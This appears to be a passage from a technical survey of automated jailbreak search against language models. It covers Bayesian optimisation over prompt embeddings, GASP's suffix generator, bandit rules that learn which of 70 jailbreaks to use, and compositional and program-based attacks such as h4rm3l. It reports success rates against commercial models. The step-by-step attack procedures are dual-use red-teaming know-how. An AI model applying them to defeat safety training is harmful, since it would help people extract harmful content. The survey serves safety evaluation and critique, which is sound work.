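*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used token lookup. The embeddings come from a public encoder and need not match the target model's. The search chose 3,072 numbers for image generators (four tokens with 768 coordinates each) and 768 numbers for text generators (six tokens with 128 coordinates each).

Both spaces are far too large for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, so the program searches only inside a box around the best point so far. It doubles the box's sides after a run of improvements, halves them after a run of failures, and restarts if the box becomes too small. The surrogate is a Gaussian process that compares the vectors after a small neural network has compressed them. The main competitor was Square Attack, a method from image classification that redraws about a tenth of the coordinates at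 random and keeps the change if the score improves.

The main test was to make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw a chosen kind of object. Each search could try up to 5,000 prompts. The program generated five images per prompt and averaged their scores, so a full search produced 25,000 images. A search succeeded if an image classifier ranked the chosen class first for most of the five images. Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 18.5% of 400 classes and Square Attack on 1.5%. For 150 broader classes, such as "bird", the rates were 42.0% and 12.7%.

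A rate of 18.5% is low for this task, because the optimiser could use the class's own name. So a good prompt probably existed for most of the 400 classes, but the search usually missed it. Almost all of the shortfall came from search error, unlike with ConvAI2, where the pool had no successes left to find.

Maus and colleagues also tried to make the chatbot Vicuna-13B produce improbable text, as measured by another language model's perplexity, and often raised the perplexity tenfold. They mention jailbreaking as a possible use but did not test it. They warn that their method needs a score with many levels, and that a yes-or-no result may be too sparse to guide it.

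*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses random projection, one way to shrink a token space. A prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each has 409,600 numbers to set. ThinkTrap instead optimises a much shorter vector, z. Like REMBO, it expands this vector with a fixed random matrix, producing one embedding for each position in the prompt. The decoder rounds each embedding to the nearest token in an open model's embedding table, since the target's table is hidden. CMA-ES then updates z from the result. Each coordinate of z affects every position, so a small step can change several words.

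ThinkTrap tries to overload a service by making the model's replies as long as possible. Its results measure reply length rather than jailbreak rates, but one is relevant to choosing the dimension of z. Li and colleagues tried five sizes, from 10 to 200 numbers, with 20 runs of each, and replies were longest at an intermediate size. Their explanation is that a larger z can express more prompts but is harder to search.

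### Letting a language model write

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InstructZero*, brought in a language model as decoder, for a harmless purpose. They wanted instructions that make ChatGPT better at simple tasks, such as finding the larger of two animals or putting a word into the plural. InstructZero works as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a vector of 10 numbers.
2. A fixed random matrix expands it into a soft prompt of three to ten token embeddings.
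3. Vicuna-13B reads the soft prompt together with five worked examples of the task, and writes an instruction.
4. ChatGPT follows the instruction on 20 validation questions, and the share it gets right is the score.
5. A Gaussian process updates its predictions, and expected improvement selects the next 25 vectors.

Chen and colleagues plot five rounds, which total 125 instructions and up to 2,500 calls to ChatGPT. The worked examples keep Vicuna on the task whatever the soft prompt is, so the ten numbers only have to determine which sensible instruction it writes.

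InstructZero had or tied for the best test accuracy on all 32 tasks. One of its two competitors had ChatGPT write the instructions. The other used the same models and the same number of soft prompts but drew the soft prompts at random. Its lower scores show that InstructZero's accuracy came partly from the surrogate's guidance and not only from the decoder. Each score is the share of 20 questions answered correctly, so it can show partial progress, unlike a plain refusal.

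Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Use Your INSTINCT*, kept the soft prompts but replaced the Gaussian process surrogate with a small neural network, because they considered the Gaussian process too weak to model such a complicated function. The network takes the decoder's hidden state as input instead of the soft prompt. Computing hidden states for every possible vector would take too long, so INSTINCT computes them once for a fixed set of soft prompts and then chooses among those. It outperformed the earlier methods across the paper's instruction-writing tasks. GASP also uses hidden states and a fixed set of candidates.

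### GASP

Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, applied latent Bayesian optimisation to jailbreaking itself. The name stands for Generative Adversarial Suffix Prompter. Like GCG, it leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix, but a language model writes the suffix in ordinary sentences. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Pretraining.** A model without safety training writes 20 to 25 suffixes for each of 519 harmful requests, 11,763 in all. Three-quarters of the requests and their suffixes serve as training data for a suffix generator.
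2. **Proposing.** For each request in the remaining quarter, the generator writes another 20 to 25 suffixes.
3. **Encoding.** The program runs each suffix back through the generator and combines the hidden states of the last layer into one vector.
4. **Scoring.** The program sends the request with one suffix to the target. A judge model rates the reply on 21 questions, each from 0 (harmful) to 2 (harmless), and the average is the score. An average below 1 counts as a success.
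5. **Searching.** The program scores two suffixes at random and fits a Gaussian process to the results. Expected improvement then picks the next suffix, and the process repeats until the program has scored six or one of them gets a perfect 0.
6. **Preference fine-tuning.** The program ranks the scored suffixes and trains the generator to favour the best one.

The last five steps repeat, so later rounds draw their candidates from an improved generator. The fine-tuning minimises

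L = L_imitate + λ · L_odds

The first term rewards the generator for reproducing the best suffix. The second compares the odds the generator gives to the best suffix and to a worse one, where a suffix with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and training would increase their ratio from 2.25. The weight λ sets how much this comparison counts.

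In Basani and Zhang's pseudocode, the acquisition step considers only the vectors of the 20 to 25 suffixes that the generator has already produced, excluding those already scored. The decoder then returns the suffix nearest to the chosen vector, which is always the suffix that the vector came from. The latent search therefore sets the order in which a short list is tested, much as Bayesian red teaming does with a far longer one. It never produces new text, although Basani and Zhang describe step 5 as exploring a continuous latent space.

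The search also has very little data to learn from. Each request allows six picks, and the first two are random, so the surrogate chooses four. It bases its first choice on two scores in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The generator writes all new prompts, and only fine-tuning changes what it tends to write.

### What GASP achieved without defences

Basani and Zhang tested GASP on 100 new harmful requests. The table gives success rates in percent under StrongREJECT, the stricter rubric by Souly and colleagues. AdvPrompter is an earlier suffix generator that needs more than text access, and ICA is a handwritten attack.

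| Attack | Attempts | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASP | 1 | 56 | 53 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| GASP | 10 | 84 | 99 | 31 | 34 | 31 |
| AdvPrompter | 1 | 48 | 51 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| AdvPrompter | 10 | 71 | 92 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| PAIR | 1 | 61 | 93 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| TAP | 1 | 67 | 98 | 26 | 11 | 4 |
| ICA | 1 | 59 | 84 | 58 | 48 | 0 |

With ten attempts, GASP clearly beats AdvPrompter, the only competitor also measured at ten. With one attempt each, GASP is not the best attack on any of the five models (on Llama 2, GCG scored 17%). The claim that GASP surpasses earlier methods in general therefore depends on comparing its ten-attempt results with their one-attempt results.

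That comparison is fairer than it looks, because one attempt by PAIR or TAP is a full search that uses many queries. Ten GASP suffixes could well take fewer queries, not counting those used for fine-tuning. With ten attempts, GASP is ahead of both on all five models. But it is unclear how many queries one GASP attempt takes. The test-time pseudocode repeats the entire search on each request, which would mean up to six queries per attempt. A single attempt by ICA, which involves no search, also beats ten by GASP on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

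The choice of judge matters more for GASP than for its competitors. GASPEval, the 21-question judge from step 4, was also one of the final judges. With GASPEval, GASP's ten-attempt rates on the three Llama models were 68%, 71% and 64%, about double the 31%, 34% and 31% measured with StrongREJECT. AdvPrompter's rates on the same models differed by only 3 or 4 points between the two judges (17%, 5% and 7% with GASPEval, against 13%, 8% and 4%). One would expect this pattern if GASP had learned to score well with the judge used in its training. Basani and Zhang instead argue that StrongREJECT misses subtle successes, and they print examples of its mistakes in both directions. Human labels on a sample of replies could settle the question, but they report none.

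GASP's advantage over AdvPrompter disappears on HarmBench, a separate set of requests, even under GASPEval. With ten attempts, GASP succeeded on 72% of requests against Mistral and 38% against Llama 2, while AdvPrompter succeeded on 76% and 39%. GASP did better on AdvBench (97% and 63%, compared with 95% and 51%), but it was trained on requests from AdvBench.

Basani and Zhang also attacked seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With ten attempts, the success rate ranged from 32% on Claude 3 Haiku to 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 47% on GPT-4o. They did not test other attacks on these models, so the results show that GASP can work on commercial systems but not that it works better than other methods.

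### Does the latent search contribute anything?

GASP combines a trained generator, a latent search and preference fine-tuning, but no published ablation separates the effect of the search from that of the fine-tuning. Basani and Zhang label one chart as a comparison with and without latent Bayesian optimisation, but in the text they describe the weaker version as the raw pretrained generator, which also lacks the fine-tuning. Its poor results on Mistral and Falcon could come from lacking either part. In another test, they keep the latent search but replace the preference fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, which lowers success.

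The missing baseline would pick six of the suffixes at random, score them, fine-tune on them, and leave everything else unchanged. The Bayesian red teaming and InstructZero papers both include a comparison with random picking at an equal budget.

Suppose a generator writes 24 prompts asking for a cake recipe, and a tester can try six. If three of the 24 would work, this baseline, picking six at random, includes at least one of them 60% of the time. If eight would work, it does so 94% of the time. The surrogate can therefore improve most on random picks when few prompts work. But then the first replies are likely to be refusals with nearly equal scores, which give the surrogate little to learn from.

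GASP faces something like the harder case on the Llama models. A single suffix from the finished system succeeds on 6% to 11% of requests there, as judged by GASPEval, so most searches would probably begin with two failures. The 21 questions may reduce this problem, because a reply that refuses but gives some useful detail can score lower than a flat refusal.

In one sensitivity test, Basani and Zhang kept the limit at six and raised the number of random picks at the start from two to three and then four, leaving fewer for the surrogate. Success against Mistral was highest with two random picks. This suggests that guided picks are more useful than random ones, but the evidence is weak because the test covers only one target model and they report no error bars.

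### Do nearby vectors have similar scores?

A surrogate can learn from past queries only if prompts with similar vectors tend to get similar scores. Bayesian red teaming provides the best evidence that they do. Its search and the random baseline used the same pool and number of queries, so the gain of 2 to 13 times must come from information in the vectors. But it predicts offensiveness, which depends heavily on topic, and sentence encoders capture topic well. A refusal may depend on differences in wording that barely change the vector.

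InstructZero allows a more direct test. Chen and colleagues did not trust distance between soft prompts alone, so they built a kernel that also compares what the resulting instructions do:

k(p, p′) = l(p)ᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ l(p′)

L holds the similarities between the soft prompts already tried, measured by distance, and l(p) holds those between a soft prompt p and each of them. S holds the similarities between ChatGPT's answers under the instructions those soft prompts produced. For two soft prompts already tried, the formula returns exactly the similarity of their answers, however far apart their vectors are. For a new soft prompt, whose answers are not yet known, it uses distance to estimate that similarity.

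Adding the answers improved accuracy on nine of ten tasks and raised the average from 0.50 to 0.66. On a sentence-negation task, accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.80. Distance between soft prompts was evidently a poor predictor of the instructions' performance. Part of the gap may be due to a weak baseline, because the printed formula for the distance-only kernel multiplies by L where the ordinary kernel would use the inverse of L.

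Lin and colleagues point out that different soft prompts often lead the decoder to write the same instruction, and so get the same score. A distance-based kernel treats these prompts as separate points, so the search may waste queries sending the target the same instruction again. INSTINCT uses hidden states to try to bring these duplicates together.

*Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (2024) plots the accuracy of many instructions against their embeddings. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, have many high-accuracy peaks, while harder tasks have fewer peaks and a more complicated surface. The plots use t-SNE to reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances. They are therefore better evidence for the number of high-accuracy regions than for how smoothly accuracy changes between them.

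Token lookup may make the search harder, because a prompt's effect can depend on the combination of tokens. In one of Maus and colleagues' examples, a few odd tokens placed before a grammar exercise made Vicuna answer in German. The tokens included the German word for "story" and an apostrophe, and without the apostrophe Vicuna no longer answered in German consistently. In their image examples, no token from a successful prompt produced the target object on its own. A search that has found three of four necessary tokens may therefore show no improvement until it finds the last.

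For jailbreaks, GASP provides the only evidence here, and it is indirect. Basani and Zhang do not report how the difference between two suffixes' scores changes with the distance between their vectors, but they compared vectors from an early, a middle and the last layer of the generator, which represent the same suffixes quite differently. The last layer gave the highest success rate against Mistral, by a modest margin. Either all three layers place similar suffixes close together, or the choice of vectors matters little when the surrogate makes only four picks.

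## What happens when the search only picks from a list of known attacks?

The smallest search space is a list, where the search variable is an item's number. Because the items have no coordinates, the only way to learn about an item is to try it.

In an early example, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues kept the wording of the request fixed and varied the sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token of its reply. These settings are the temperature and two cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p.

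Suppose a model that refuses to give cake recipes is asked for one, and the first word of its reply has a 0.96 probability of being "Sorry" and a 0.01 probability of being "Sure". A top-p cut-off of 0.9 leaves only "Sorry". A top-k cut-off of 5 may also keep "Sure", and then about one reply in a hundred will start with it. Consistent with this, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) reports that its search for harmful replies on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded more than 90% of the time with every top-k setting tested, and notably less often with top-p.

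A tester can try every attack on a short list. With dozens of attacks and thousands of requests, that takes too many queries, so the tester needs a rule for choosing which attack to try on which request.

### The bandit problem and regret

The standard model for choosing which attack to try next is a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different, unknown payout rates. Each round, the gambler plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Playing the machine with the best record so far earns money now, while playing another may reveal a better one. In a jailbreak search, each request is a round, each attack is a machine, and the payout is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0.

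Regret measures how much a rule loses by having to learn. Write r_t(i) for the verdict that attack i would get on request t, and i_t for the attack that the rule actually chose. Over T requests,

regret = max over i of Σ r_t(i) − Σ r_t(i_t)

The first term is the score of the best single attack, chosen with hindsight and used every time. Suppose a tester has 100 requests for cake recipes and three attacks, which would succeed on 60, 35 and 10 of them. Choosing an attack at random for each request gives 35 successes on average, so the regret is 60 − 35 = 25. A rule that learns from earlier results and gets 52 successes has a regret of 8, or 0.08 per request.

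A rule with zero regret matches the best single attack, but choosing a different attack for each request could do better. If one attack works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the best single attack scores 50%, while a tester who knew which to use on each request would score 100%.

### EXP3

EXP3, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation, makes no assumption about how the verdicts arise. They may drift over time, for example because a provider updates the model. The rule gives each of n attacks a weight w, starting at 1, and repeats four steps:

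1. Turn the weights into probabilities, p(i) = (1 − λ) · w(i) / Σw + λ/n, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Draw one attack with these probabilities and try it on the next request.
3. Divide the verdict by the probability of having chosen that attack.
4. Multiply that attack's weight by exp(λ/n × the result of step 3).

The division in step 3 makes up for the attacks that the rule did not try. An attack chosen a tenth of the time gets ten points for each success, so its average score per round matches its true success rate. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that this works only if every attack always has some chance of being chosen. The λ/n in step 1 guarantees that chance.

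With four attacks and λ = 0.2, each attack starts with a probability of 0.25. If the first one tried succeeds, its score is 1/0.25 = 4 and its weight rises to exp(0.2), or 1.22. Its probability rises to 0.28, and the others fall to 0.24. If an attack fails, the weights and probabilities stay the same.

The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives EXP3's regret as at most proportional to √(Tn ln n). For 70 attacks (n) and 9,036 requests (T), this expression is about 1,640, or 0.18 per request, before any constant factor. If the verdict for every attack on every request were known, the expression would be √(T ln n), or about 0.02 per request, but getting those verdicts would take 70 times as many queries. The guarantee for EXP3 is therefore loose at this scale, and experiments are needed to show whether EXP3 is useful.

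### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling treats each attack's success probability as fixed and uses a Beta distribution to describe what the tester knows about it. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. For each request, the tester draws one number from every attack's distribution and tries the attack with the highest draw.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses Beta(4, 3) as the starting belief for an attack with a past success rate of 60%. This belief has a mean of 4/7, or 0.57. If the attack then fails three times, the belief becomes Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 0.40.

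After the update, the rule tries other attacks more often. Suppose the only alternative is an untested attack with the belief Beta(1, 1), under which every success probability is equally likely. Its draw is higher than the first attack's 43% of the time before the three failures and 60% of the time after them. The rule still tries the first attack on 40% of requests, so a run of bad luck does not rule it out.

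### Learning to choose among 70 jailbreaks

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla and colleagues tested these rules on 15 open-weight models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether someone with no expertise could learn which of 70 published jailbreaks to use. Each rule first learned from 9,036 harmful requests, trying one jailbreak on each. In the main version of the test, the researchers then stopped updating the rule and applied it to 1,239 new requests.

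With one try per request, Thompson sampling beat uniform random choice by 37 percentage points on average, and EXP3 beat it by about 27. Much of the advantage came from matching the jailbreak to the model. The jailbreak with the best average across all models succeeded on 73% of requests overall but only 6% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling found a less obvious jailbreak for that model and succeeded on 49%.

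Shukla and colleagues also tested whether the learning carries over between domains. They divided the requests into six domains, such as finance and healthcare, and tested each rule on a domain that was not used to train it. The averages stayed within about six points of those in the main test.

| Rule | Verdicts seen per request | Uses the request's text | Average success on an unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
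| Randomised weighted majority | 70 | No | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | 1 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | 1 | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | 1 | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | 1 | Yes | 47.2% |

Thompson sampling came within two points of the rule that saw all 70 verdicts. EXP3 may have done worse partly because it never stops choosing at random. The usual formula for λ gives about 0.14 here, so one pick in seven ignores everything the rule has learned. (The formula that Shukla and colleagues print leaves out the number of requests. Taken literally, it would make every pick random, so it is probably a misprint.)

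The learning phase needs to be long. When the rules had to learn on the 1,239 test requests themselves, success fell sharply for every rule that receives one verdict at a time. If 1,239 requests are spread evenly, each jailbreak gets about 18 tries, and its estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. With 9,036 requests, each jailbreak gets 129 tries, and the standard error is at most about 4 points.

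A simpler plan, trying all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keeping the best, would use a similar number of queries. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests can make this plan pick a poor jailbreak. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they found an order in which a poor jailbreak did best on the first 129 requests. It then succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same order. But they searched for that order deliberately, and a tester could avoid the problem by shuffling the requests. They also appeal to a guarantee that holds for any order, but it applies to EXP3, not Thompson sampling.

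### Why reading the request did not help

LinUCB, SquareCB and LinearCB are contextual bandit algorithms, which use the request to choose an attack. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) places them between algorithms that assume fixed success rates and EXP3, which assumes nothing about the rates, because contextual bandits allow success rates to change from round to round as long as the observed context explains the change. Here the context was an embedding of the request with the jailbreak already applied, compressed to between 10 and 32 numbers.

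All three of these algorithms did worse than Thompson sampling, which ignores the request, although matching jailbreaks to requests can in principle beat the best single jailbreak. LinearCB performed close to random choice. Shukla and colleagues say the reason is not entirely clear, but they suspect an interaction between the vectors and the method that predicts success from them.

LinUCB fits a separate set of weights for each jailbreak, so it can learn that one jailbreak usually works even if the vectors contain nothing useful. LinearCB and SquareCB fit one set of weights for all 70, so they can tell good jailbreaks from bad ones only through the vectors. This could explain their poor results if the compressed embeddings contain little information about whether a model will refuse. The embedding searches raised the same doubt.

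Different jailbreaks work on different requests, so a contextual algorithm had something to learn. When Shukla and colleagues allowed several different jailbreaks per request, success rose by up to 19 points with two tries and up to 36 points with five. With five tries, average success across the 15 models reached 97%.

### What the 44% baseline means for the 97%

When Shukla and colleagues sent the test requests without a jailbreak, the models complied with 44% of them. The jailbreaks therefore account for between 53 and 56 percentage points of the 97% success rate. The exact figure depends on how many of the 3% of requests that failed had needed no jailbreak.

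On that reading, the search is still very effective. The models did not give a harmful answer to 56% of requests at first, and the search got one for at least 53 of those 56 percentage points, or about 95% of those requests. But because the models gave harmful answers to the other 44% at baseline, the 97% figure overstates the effect of the attack and isn't comparable with success rates from test sets whose requests the models nearly always refuse.

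The baseline is high partly because of how the requests were written. Almost half are "complex", meaning they put the harmful aim in technical language, and many of these came from a language model instructed to write them that way. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with 50% of the complex requests and 39% of the simple ones. Some of the successes may therefore have occurred because the requests look like ordinary professional questions.

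The five-try results also need some discounting because the baseline effectively had only one try. The models ran without randomness, so repeating the plain request would have given the same answer each time. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed with the labels on about 94% of a validation set, and its false positives add up over five tries. It was also one of the 15 target models, which the researchers defend by arguing that judging a reply is a different task from answering the request.

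If Thompson sampling averaged about 85% and led random choice by 37 points, then random choice succeeded on roughly half of the requests, hardly more than using no jailbreak. Many attacks on the list do worse than no jailbreak, and the weakest averaged 5%, so much of what the bandit learns is which attacks to avoid.

This matters most for a test in which Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 strongest jailbreaks. With only the ten weakest left, the best rules succeeded about 50% of the time, against about 20% for random choice. They present this as evidence that the approach works even with poor jailbreaks. But 50% is only six points above the rate for sending the request unchanged, so most of the rules' gain over random choice made up for how much worse random choice did than the unchanged request.

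### Learning on one model and attacking another

A tester with limited access to the target can do the learning on a proxy model. Shukla and colleagues ran EXP3's learning phase on each model and used the resulting probabilities to choose attacks on the others. With probabilities learned on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, attacks succeeded on 87% of requests against the 27-billion-parameter version, compared with 89% when EXP3 learned on the larger model directly. Probabilities learned on the 4-billion-parameter version gave 82%. Transfer between different developers' models also worked in some cases. With probabilities learned on Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded on 83% to 91% of requests against four Gemma models.

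These are favourable cases, since several jailbreaks work well on the Gemma models. Transfer should be harder when the target has unusual weaknesses. For example, the jailbreaks that worked best on the two gpt-oss models differed from those that worked best elsewhere, so a rule trained on another model would favour the wrong ones.

The only proprietary target was xAI's Grok. Jailbreaks chosen using probabilities learned on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded on 21% of requests. Shukla and colleagues call the test preliminary and found that the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day. They also note that such services filter inputs in ways outsiders can't inspect, so the result describes the whole service and not just the model. Without the success rate for unmodified requests on Grok, we can't tell how much the learned choice of jailbreak contributed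 to the 21%.

### Choosing a strategy and writing the text

A fixed list of attacks can't adapt its wording to a particular refusal. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines a short list with free-form writing. Its method, the Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), has a list of six general strategies. Four are for getting past a refusal, and two are for making an answer more specific or more complete. Each strategy is an instruction to an attacker language model, which writes the prompt.

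The feedback comes from Jev, a judge model that returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing an assessment. For each reply, Jev estimates the probability that the target engaged with the request and how specific the reply was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the product of the two, so a reply with an engagement probability of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.5 scores 0.40, and a reply that sounds willing but contains nothing scores close to zero. Jev also rates relevance and completeness.

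JSB runs six conversations in parallel. After each reply, it applies one of three rules:

- If the score improved and the target engaged, the attacker works on whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness.
- If not, the conversation switches to a strategy that it has not yet tried.
- If it has tried every strategy and is still stuck, it restarts from the best state found in any of the six conversations.

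Despite its name, JSB is not a bandit algorithm in the sense of EXP3 or Thompson sampling. It keeps no estimate of how often each strategy works and does not carry what it learns from one request to the next.

The table gives average success rates, in percent, with ten queries per request, according to the HarmBench classifier. The other attacks used the same attacker model. AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own library of strategies.

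| Attack | AdvBench, five open models | MaliciousInstruct, five open models | AdvBench, three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 84.4 | 95.2 | 54.3 |
| TAP | 72.6 | 87.0 | 48.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 78.8 | 21.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6 | 72.2 | 23.3 |

JSB's headline figure of 89.8% on open models is the average of its first two results. On AdvBench, the only benchmark used for both open and closed models, its success rate was 30 percentage points lower on the closed ones. The closed models were small versions, and the rate ranged from 19% on Claude Haiku 5.5 to 78% on GPT-4.1 mini.

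JSB is low-dimensional only in its choice among six strategies. The prompts are free text, so JSB is a free-form search with a small controller that picks the strategy. If the six conversations take turns, ten queries allow two prompts in four of them and one in the other two. Each conversation can therefore change strategy at most once before its last query, and none can reach the restart rule. The comparison with TAP and PAIR changes both the judge and the strategy rules, so JSB's lead could come as much from Jev's more detailed feedback as from switching strategies.

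*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system and measured separately the effects of choosing the attack style and training the prompt writers. The method uses a true bandit algorithm to choose among ten attack styles, each with its own language model trained to write prompts in that style. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with one attempt per request and a keyword judge, an untrained writer with random styles succeeded 38.5% of the time. Adding the bandit raised this to 50.9%, and training the writers without the bandit raised it to 55.8%. Doing both raised it to 58.7%, so the bandit added only about three percentage points once the writers were trained.

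Ziakas and colleagues also propose diagnosing a model's weaknesses from the styles the bandit uses most, but their own results give reason for caution. They ran two bandit algorithms on four models, and on three of the four, the algorithms used different styles most often. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, one algorithm used a single style for 71% of its attempts, while the other used that style for 10%. A bandit algorithm needs only one option that works well enough, and an early success can lead it to repeat that option without testing the others enough to identify a better one.

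## What is gained by searching over combinations of attacks?

A searcher can exhaust a list of known attacks, but combining those attacks gives many more candidates to try. Twenty attacks give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples.

This larger space has structure that a bare list lacks, because each component appears in many combinations. Suppose a tester has 20 ways of rewording a request for a cake recipe and applies two different ones in turn. If each rewording always added the same amount to the score in a given position, 39 numbers (one baseline, plus 19 differences for each of the two positions) would determine the scores of all 380 ordered pairs. The tester could then predict most pairs without trying them, but these predictions fail if a rewording's effect depends on which other rewording it is paired with.

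### Do combinations beat their parts?

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple rewordings. They applied each pair to 520 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A pair counted as a gain if both rewordings were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either rewording alone. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of pairs met both conditions, and no pair outperformed both of its rewordings on all three models.

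In many pairs, one rewording erased the other. Even when both remained, most pairs did no better than their rewordings did alone. One of the 12 rewordings was far stronger than the rest and succeeded alone on 47% to 70% of requests. Pairs that ended with it did better than the weaker rewording alone, but worse than the strong one alone.

The 5% to 14% figure is only a rough estimate. Bugnot and colleagues set aside about half of the pairs because the two rewordings rarely both survived, and those pairs count as failures. But even a tiny increase counted as a gain, so some of the gains may be noise.

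Combinations can also help just by giving the searcher more attacks to try. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, built thousands of two- and three-step combinations from 20 reversible text transformations. The program drew 25 combinations at random for each request and recorded a success if any worked. It succeeded on 84% to 91% of 320 HarmBench requests against five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

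A random combination rarely worked. Trying each of the 20 transformations once did about as well as trying 25 combinations, so a combination was on average no better than a single transformation. Combinations helped because there were thousands of them, so a search could continue after all 20 single transformations had failed.

The number of possible combinations can overstate the size of the useful space. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) describes a program that builds attacks on GPT-5 from text and image components, six at a time. It never used some components, and several others never succeeded, but it tried those too rarely to show that they are useless.

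### Attacks as programs

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, wrote each attack as a short program that chains text transformations, and searched for better programs. In each round:

1. The search picks 15 example programs from a pool.
2. A language model reads them and writes 20 new programs.
3. The search tests each new program on five harmful requests.
4. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool.

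Against GPT-4o, picking examples by their past success worked better than picking them at random. By the tenth round, after up to 1,000 queries, the 20 best programs had an average success rate above 80%. That figure is probably too high, because each program's rate is a very noisy estimate from five requests and the average includes only the highest estimates. If all 200 programs written by then had a true success rate of 50%, about six would succeed on all five requests by luck and about 31 on four of them, so the top 20 would average 86%.

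Doumbouya and colleagues also tested the ten best programs for each model on 50 requests, which gives a better estimate. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B, 88% on GPT-3.5, 82% on Claude 3 Haiku, 74% on Llama 3 8B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had noticed the harmful traffic and added filters to the researchers' account before the Claude tests, so those two rates aren't comparable with the others. The judge's precision was 72%, meaning human raters disagreed with more than a quarter of the successes it recorded.

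In an ablation, the researchers removed the specialised, human-designed transformations and left two general-purpose ones, one of which can run any code. The search could still express the same attacks, but its 20 best programs averaged less than 70% even after 80 rounds. The loss was therefore search error, not approximation error, which means the specialised transformations helped by making good attacks easier to find.

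Across 10,460 generated programs, success generally rose with the number of transformations. The search had built these programs from examples that already worked, while Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, which may explain why the results for pairs seem to conflict with this trend. A search can find useful combinations even when most are useless. The search may be hard to guide, though, because some programs that differed only slightly had very different success rates.

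### Learning a sequence of edits

*When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) presents RLbreaker, which uses reinforcement learning to choose how to edit a prompt. At each step, a small neural network uses an embedding of the current prompt to pick one of five operations: rephrase it, shorten it, expand it, write a similar one, or merge it with another. A language model then makes the edit. With at most five steps, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 full-length sequences of operations, although each can produce many different texts.

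During training, the reward is the similarity between the target's reply and the answer a model without safety training gives to the same question. This gives the search more to learn from than a keyword rule that returns only 0 or 1, and it led to more successful attacks.

With GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of test requests against Llama 2 70B, 100% against Mixtral and 36.9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. PAIR reached 0.9%, 15.0% and 9.1%. GPTFUZZER, which picks similar edits at random, reached 15.0%, 56.9% and 10.3%.

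RLbreaker succeeded less often when random choice or a language model replaced its trained network. But neither replacement had a training phase, so both probably also lacked the prompts from training that RLbreaker starts each test with. The ablation may therefore overstate the value of choosing the right edit. When the network instead had to add one token at a time from the whole vocabulary, it never succeeded.

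*MAJIC* (2025) also learns an order in which to apply several strategies. LASH replaces the sequence with a blend.

### How LASH mixes attacks

Nafi and colleagues designed LASH because no single attack was best everywhere. Among the four black-box methods they compared, TAP did best on three of the six target models, and three other methods did best on one each. LASH takes prompts from several methods and blends them separately for each request:

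1. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo each supply one prompt, called a seed, using at most 5, 5 and 10 queries.
2. The program chooses a subset of the seeds. It starts with all three, then tries pairs and finally single seeds.
3. It draws eight random sets of weights for the subset.
4. For each set, a language model reads the request, the seeds and the weights, and writes one prompt that blends the seeds in those proportions.
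5. The program sends this prompt to the target. A reply with a refusal phrase scores 0, and a judge model scores any other reply from 0 to 10.
6. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring weights and makes slightly altered copies to bring the batch back to eight. After two such generations, the program moves on to the next subset.

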